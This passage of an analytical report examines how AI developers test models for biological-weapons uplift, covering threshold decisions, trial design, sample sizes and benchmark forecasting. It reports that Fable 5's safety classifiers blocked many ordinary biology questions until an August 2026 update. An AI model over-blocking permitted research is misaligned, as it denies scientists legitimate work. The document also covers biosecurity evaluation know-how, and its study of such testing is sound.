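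By this standard, both statements about Mythos 5 can be true. A model might save a skilled team months of work and improve its chances, but the team might still need a specialist to choose the right approach. Anthropic had announced the problem with its wording before it published the Mythos 5 results, so it did not invent the distinction to excuse that model. But the company redefined the threshold as its models approached it, and the new definition is harder to meet.

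Anthropic did not declare the threshold crossed because of two weaknesses it reported in Mythos 5. The model rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new, and its strategic judgement was poor. For example, it sometimes noticed a flaw in a plan and carried on regardless. But Anthropic thought that the model might already be able to replace a world-class expert in a few areas. It therefore released the public version, Fable 5, with new classifiers that restrict advanced biological research, and gave vetted users access to the full abilities.

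Anthropic made a similar decision about the next model in the series, Mythos 5.1. Its *System Card* (2026), published in September, places the model below the threshold for novel weapons "with some uncertainty", and the public version kept the same biological safeguards.

### Models judged by comparison

Anthropic does not assess every release from scratch, since a weaker model should be acceptable if a stronger one was. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 concludes that the model did not advance beyond the company's most capable one, and its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 makes a similar comparison with Fable 5. The *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 describes that model as less capable than the larger ones.

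This saves much expert time, and fixed question sets make the comparison easy. On the VCT, for example, Opus 4.8 scored 47%, well below Mythos Preview. The comparison is less reliable when it rests on general ability. Mythos Preview was much more capable overall than Opus 4.6 but did worse on a test of evading the safety checks on DNA orders. A generally weaker model could still be better at the step that matters most to an attacker. The comparison also requires equally strong safeguards, since a weaker model with looser safeguards might give an attacker more help.

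### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The Future of Life Institute surveyed seven developers in July 2025 and listed a human uplift trial only for Anthropic, not for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI. OpenAI's 2024 trial used GPT-4, which the company had already released.

OpenAI's question set measured what GPT-6 Astra knew about biological risk, while the findings from SecureBio's outside tests concerned which requests the later GPT-6.2 Astra refused, so the two sets of results cannot confirm or contradict each other.

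In Ho and Berg's review, Google DeepMind relied on fixed question sets even more than OpenAI did. The Future of Life Institute listed no uplift trial for Google DeepMind, so there were no results from human participants to check its scores against.

### How much rests on judgement

Critics object that outsiders cannot check how Anthropic reaches its decisions. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the company was right to release that model with its existing safeguards, but that its process "is breaking down" and might not give the right answer for later models. Anthropic itself acknowledges, in discussing Mythos Preview, that its conclusions increasingly depend on subjective judgements instead of results that are easy to interpret.

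Anthropic discloses that the rubric for the virus-planning trial has 96 points and 18 critical failures, but not what they are. Readers cannot tell whether a critical failure is a subtle error that only a specialist would notice or an obvious one that most biologists would correct before starting. An average of 4.3 critical failures would be reassuring if the errors were subtle, but much less so if they were obvious.

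Even a published rubric would not explain how Anthropic weighed one test against another. For Mythos 5, the crop exercise, the gene-therapy test and the experts' praise counted towards crossing the threshold, while the model's weak ideas and poor judgement counted against. Anthropic also gave less weight to impressive test results in general, because AI systems tend to do worse in real work than in tests. This is a fair lesson from experience, but without a limit on how much less weight test results get, Anthropic could use the same argument to conclude that no result, however strong, shows a model has crossed the threshold.

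Anthropic also places the burden of proof differently for the two thresholds. It assumes that Mythos 5 can help with known weapons unless there is compelling evidence that it cannot. This assumption is easy to adopt because the safeguards already exist. For novel weapons, Anthropic looked for evidence that the model had crossed the threshold. Requiring such evidence makes false alarms less likely, but it also makes a missed danger more likely in a case that the company itself considers close to the threshold.

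The company has reasons for relying on judgement. Its most objective tests are saturated, so even careful reporting of their results cannot settle the question. It also cannot build a model's biological designs to see whether they work. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic added that it had limited access to information about state weapons programmes, and so did not fully understand which abilities would matter to them. Publishing a detailed rubric for reconstructing a virus could also help an attacker by showing which mistakes to avoid.

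That last reason does not apply to everything Anthropic leaves out. For Mythos Preview, the company published the experts' median rating and the rule for interpreting it. For Mythos 5, it reported that two biology experts rated the model at or above the level of a knowledgeable specialist, but it gave neither the median nor the number of top ratings. Several reviewers said the model had given design help that "few people could provide on demand", which is close to the wording of the top rating. To apply April's rule to June's model, readers need to know how many experts gave it a 4, the top rating, and that number would not help anyone build a weapon.

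## Designs that fix the rules and leave the questions free

Anthropic let experts question Mythos Preview freely but decided beforehand what their ratings would mean. Researchers can set every other part of a study in advance too, and let participants choose their own questions, as an attacker would.

### What the plan settles in advance

Suppose researchers want to know whether a model helps beginners rescue a batch of beer that has stopped fermenting. Before recruiting anyone, they would write down six things.

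| Part of the plan | Example | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Adults who have never brewed, with their experience of AI measured first | Dismissing a surprising result afterwards because the participants were too skilled or too unskilled |
| Baseline tools | Web search on laptops that block chatbots | Hidden use of AI in the comparison group |
| Time and rounds | Ten hours each, with unlimited questions | Giving one group more chances to succeed |
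| Stopping rule | Everyone may use the full ten hours, and the researchers analyse the results once | Stopping when the result looks right |
| Blinded scoring | Judges assess each batch without knowing who had the model | Marking one group more generously |
| Decision | What the developer will do after a high, low or unclear result | Explaining away an unwelcome result |

The stopping rule has to cover the whole trial. Researchers who check for a difference five times as the results arrive, with a 5% significance threshold each time, have about a 14% chance of finding one when none exists. A developer hoping to find no effect could stop recruiting before the trial is large enough to detect one. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends setting numerical limits in advance for pausing or ending data collection, for example if too many people drop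 out of one group.

Judges can work without knowing who had the model, but participants always know whether they had it. Experts told Paskov and colleagues that people's expectations of AI may therefore affect the results. For instance, someone who trusts the model may keep trying for longer or check the work less carefully. Logging how long people work and how often they revise would show whether one group put in more effort.

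The decision rule needs a third option for unclear results. A developer might promise to add safeguards if the whole 95% interval for U lies above 2, and not to add them if the whole interval lies below 2. If the interval includes 2, the developer would add them provisionally and run a larger trial. Without this third option, the developer could treat an unclear result as reassurance, as Amazon's two-way rule allowed.

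A fixed plan should not stop anyone from following up an unexpected finding. If an expert finds a danger that the plan didn't cover, the researchers can report it as exploratory. They can't confirm it with the data that suggested it, but they can make it the main outcome of a new study with different participants.

### Where the guidance differs

Vaccaro and colleagues focus on harmful tasks and want every study to measure people alone, the AI system alone, and people with the system. *Principles and Guidelines* gives 33 guidelines for randomized trials of AI on any subject. These trials compare groups of people, so a researcher could follow the guidelines without testing the AI system alone. Paskov and colleagues collected practitioners' remedies for problems they had faced in their work.

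NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) covers every kind of test, from question sets to laboratory trials. For red teams that test safeguards, it recommends defining a goal and a measure of success, and comparing the team's skills, resources and time with an attacker's. It also recommends that any proxy task be at least as easy as causing the real harm, so that failure at the proxy is evidence that the team would also fail to cause the harm.

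All this guidance is new. *Principles and Guidelines* acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether following it improves research. NIST's document is a voluntary draft, revised after comments from more than 70 experts. Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* records that the second consultation closed in March 2025 and lists no final version.

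The guidance conflicts on how to handle participants who break the rules. Some experts told Paskov and colleagues that they would remove anyone in the comparison group who secretly used AI, or let people admit it after the study without penalty. *Principles and Guidelines* keeps everyone in their original group for the main analysis, a method called intention to treat. Removing people can undo the balance that random assignment created, because those who cheat may be the most determined.

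However, keeping them hides some of the uplift. Suppose a model raises the success rate from 6.6% to 33%, and a fifth of the comparison group secretly use it. That group's success rate will be 11.9% (0.8 × 6.6% + 0.2 × 33%), so U will appear to be 2.8 instead of 5. A secondary analysis in the same guidelines can correct for this by dividing the difference in success, 21.1 percentage points, by the difference in the share of people using the model, 0.8. This gives the true difference of 26.4 points, provided the model helps cheats as much as it helps everyone else. A safety decision should consider both analyses.

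Vaccaro and colleagues are also inconsistent about how well a harmless proxy must predict results on other tasks. They require it to explain more than a quarter of the variation in the main text but accept a correlation of 0.25 in the appendix, which corresponds to only about 6%.

### How many people a trial needs

The number of people depends on the smallest effect that the researchers want to detect and on how often they are willing to miss it. Power is the chance that a trial detects an effect that really exists. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend at least 95% power, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. A standard approximation gives the number of people in each group:

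n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the baseline success rate and p₂ is the success rate with the AI system. The values z₁ and z₂ are the standard normal values for the false-alarm rate and the power. Both are 1.645 for a one-sided test for an increase, with a 5% false-alarm rate and 95% power.

In Active Site's laboratory trial, 6.6% of the internet group completed the core tasks. A fivefold rise would take that rate to 33%, and detecting it requires 10.82 × 0.283 / 0.0697, or about 44 people in each group. A doubling would take it to 13.2%, which requires 10.82 × 0.176 / 0.00436, or about 440 in each group. The doubling requires more people because the difference is only a quarter as large, and the formula divides by the square of the difference. Active Site's 153 participants were enough to detect a fivefold rise but far too few to detect a doubling reliably.

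These figures are approximate, especially the first. With 44 people in the internet group, the researchers would expect only about three successes, and a statistical test suited to such small numbers would need a somewhat larger group. The assumed baseline may also be wrong, since Active Site's forecast of its own baseline was nearly three times too high. If the true baseline were 2%, detecting a fivefold rise would take about 185 people per group instead of 44.

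A plan can let researchers check the overall success rate partway through, without seeing who was in which group, and recruit more people if successes are rare. One industry expert suggested to Paskov and colleagues that AI agents could stand in for people in pilot studies. Such pilots might expose a badly designed task, but they wouldn't show how often beginners succeed.

A public body could afford a large trial, if not one for every model. At Active Site's cost of about $12,400 per participant, a trial with 880 people would cost about $11 million. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab has £100 million of government money, according to Hindustan Times.

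### Showing that an effect is small

A trial that finds "no significant difference" may have been too small to detect one. If a model doubles the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial with 50 people in each group will miss the effect about 70% of the time, so a developer that wanted a reassuring result could get one by running a small trial.

Equivalence testing puts the burden of proof on the claim of safety. The researchers choose a margin, the smallest effect that would worry them, and then test whether they can rule out an effect that large. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend two one-sided tests, one against a large increase and one against a large decrease. To run both, the researchers calculate a 90% interval for the effect and check that all of it lies within the margins. For a safety decision, only the test against an increase matters. A small trial usually fails because its interval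 is wide, so the developer has a reason to run a large one.

Whether Active Site's main result rules out a worrying increase depends on the margin. Its 95% interval for U ran from 0.24 to 2.62, and the corresponding 90% interval would run from about 0.29 to 2.15. The trial would have ruled out a worrying increase with a margin of 5 but not with a margin of 2. Researchers therefore have to choose the margin before they see the data.

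If 6.6% of people succeed without the model and the model makes no difference, the trial would need about 310 people in each group to have a 95% chance of ruling out a rise of 6.6 percentage points. When hardly anyone can do the task unaided, the margin should be an absolute rise like this one, because even a large ratio may mean very few extra successes.

A task that is too hard can also produce false reassurance. If nobody in either large group succeeds, the confidence interval for the difference will be narrow and close to zero, and the model will pass. A third group that could consult a human expert would expose this problem, because if even the expert's help made no difference, the trial had little chance of detecting help from a model.

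### Missed dangers and false alarms

Vaccaro and colleagues argue that overlooking a model that helps someone cause a catastrophe does more harm than a false alarm. They accept a 5% significance threshold and share OpenAI's concern about strict corrections for multiple tests. *Principles and Guidelines* sets a stricter threshold of 0.5% for new claims about AI's effects, because false findings in a young field could set bad precedents.

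Suppose researchers run 2,000 trials, each testing a different model, with 440 people per group. One hundred of the models double the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, and the rest make no difference.

| Threshold | Dangerous models detected | Dangerous models missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 5 | 95 |
| 0.5% | 76 | 24 | about 10 |

The stricter threshold prevents about 85 false alarms but misses 19 additional dangerous models. It is the better choice only if missing a dangerous model is less than about 4.5 times as bad as a false alarm. That may be true when testing whether AI makes office workers more productive, which the guidelines also cover, but it seems unlikely for biological weapons. If the researchers could afford it, raising the number of people in each group from 440 to about 720 would restore 95% power at the stricter threshold.

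Vaccaro and colleagues recommend accepting a 5% chance of each error, a false alarm or a missed effect. This improves on the common standard of 80% power, which leaves a 20% chance of missing a real effect. But if missing a danger is much worse than a false alarm, researchers could accept a 10% chance of a false alarm to reduce the chance of missing a doubling to 2.5%. This would take about 425 people per group, slightly fewer than before.

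The same reasoning applies to adding safeguards. If missing a danger is R times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should add safeguards whenever the probability of danger is above 1 / (1 + R). With R = 20, that is about 4.8%.

False alarms do harm. Hindustan Times reports that the safety classifiers on Anthropic's Fable 5 blocked many ordinary biology questions, and that an update in August 2026 cut mistaken blocks by about 85%. Some of the people affected may have been working on treatments or vaccines. Needless restrictions could also make researchers and officials less willing to act on the next warning.

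R, the harm from a missed danger divided by the harm from a false alarm, rises when more precise safeguards make fewer mistaken blocks. If those blocks were the only harm from a false alarm, cutting them by 85% would raise R from 20 to about 133, and the developer should then add safeguards once the probability of danger reached about 0.7%. If R were a million, that threshold would be one in a million. No feasible trial could show that the danger was less likely than that, so running one would be pointless. A developer that argues from the harm of missed dangers should therefore state roughly what value of R it assumes.

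### From the question set to the trial and back

NIST advises developers to consider cheap tests first, which may show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and to move to more expensive and precise tests if the results are unclear or worrying. A fuller sequence would be:

1. Every new model answers the same fixed questions.
2. If scores rise, experts question the model freely.
3. If the experts find a new kind of help, researchers run a pre-registered trial to see whether it gives people uplift.
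4. If the trial confirms the finding, specialists turn it into unpublished questions for the next model.

Developers already do parts of this. Fixed questions are routine, and Anthropic has used expert red-teaming and pre-registered a decision rule for at least one trial. But it has often run several kinds of test on one model without waiting for the result of one to trigger the next. The fourth step seems to be only a proposal, as is the secure registry that Vaccaro and colleagues want national institutes to run.

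The sequence saves money, but a dangerous model that one step misses never reaches the next. If each of the first three steps catches 80% of the dangerous models that reach it, the sequence catches at most 51% of them (0.8³). For example, a rule that called in experts only when the Virology Capabilities Test score rose would have left them out of the testing of Mythos 5. Developers could reduce this risk by scheduling some expert sessions regardless of scores and by choosing some models for them at random.

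A saturated question set creates the opposite problem, because every model would score high and go on to the experts, and the first step would save nothing. NIST also warns that a more realistic test may not confirm a worrying result from a cheap benchmark, so a high score is a reason to investigate. Since a trial can take months, the developer has to decide in advance which safeguards will apply in the meantime.

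A question made from a finding enters the new set because an earlier model gave useful help at least once, perhaps by luck. Comparing a lucky answer with a new model's first attempt would make the new model look worse than it is, so both models should make several fresh attempts at each question. The questions also have to stay out of training data.

### Predicting uplift from benchmark scores

The regression that Vaccaro and colleagues propose for forecasting uplift treats it as a weighted sum of benchmark scores:

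U = β₁B₁ + β₂B₂ + … + βₙBₙ

Each B is a model's score on one benchmark, and each β is a weight that researchers estimate from past trials. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using different benchmarks for biology and for cybersecurity, but they have not fitted the formula to any data.

The formula has two problems that need fixing first. It has no constant term, so a model that scored zero on every benchmark would have a predicted U of 0, meaning nobody who used it could succeed. A useless model should have a U of about 1. It also doesn't cap U, whose maximum depends on the baseline. Predicting the success rate with AI and dividing it by a measured baseline would solve both problems, provided the prediction stayed between 0% and 100%.

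The shortage of data is harder to fix. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine earlier evaluations, seven of which test biological tasks, alone or alongside chemical ones. Four report no ratio, and the other five give nine values of U in total, for several different tasks. Virus reconstruction has only three values: 1.32 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 1.82 for Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5. A regression with three benchmarks would normally fit three values exactly, even if the benchmarks had nothing to do with uplift.

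Trials of the same model can also disagree. In tests of whether people could draft a plan to acquire a biological weapon, Anthropic reported a U for Sonnet 3.7 of 2.1 in that model's system card and 1.5 in the later card for Opus 4. Sonnet 3.7's benchmark scores cannot predict both figures, so the difference must come from chance, the participants or the way Anthropic ran the trials. A regression would need enough trials to average out this variation.

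A common rule of thumb requires at least ten observations for each predictor, so three benchmarks would need about 30 trial results. At two large trials a year, with one model in each, that would take 15 years. Testing three models in every trial would cut that to five years, but each trial would then need more participants. In either case, most of the data would describe obsolete models. The relationship between benchmark scores and trial results could also change as people become better at using AI and ordinary search tools improve.

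The benchmarks are a further limitation. Amazon's three Nova models scored almost the same on WMDP-Bio, so those scores could explain little of any difference in uplift between them. Newer models also tend to improve on many benchmarks at once, which makes it hard to tell which abilities matter for uplift. A regression might still give reasonable forecasts for minor updates that resemble the models in its data, even if its individual weights meant little.

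A developer that runs a trial only when the forecast exceeds a preset limit should compare the top of the forecast's range with that limit. If the limit is U = 3 and the forecast is 1.8 plus or minus 1.5, a trial is still necessary, because the true value could be as high as 3.3. With so little data, most forecasts would probably have a range at least this wide, so the method would save few trials at first.

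Developers could start collecting evidence now by registering a forecast before every trial and publishing it with the result. Paskov and colleagues report a related suggestion from one expert, who wanted researchers to record what they expected a trial's results to imply about the real world. After a few trials, developers could compare the regression's errors with those of a simple guess, such as the average U from earlier trials of the same task. If the regression did no better, its forecasts would not justify skipping a trial.
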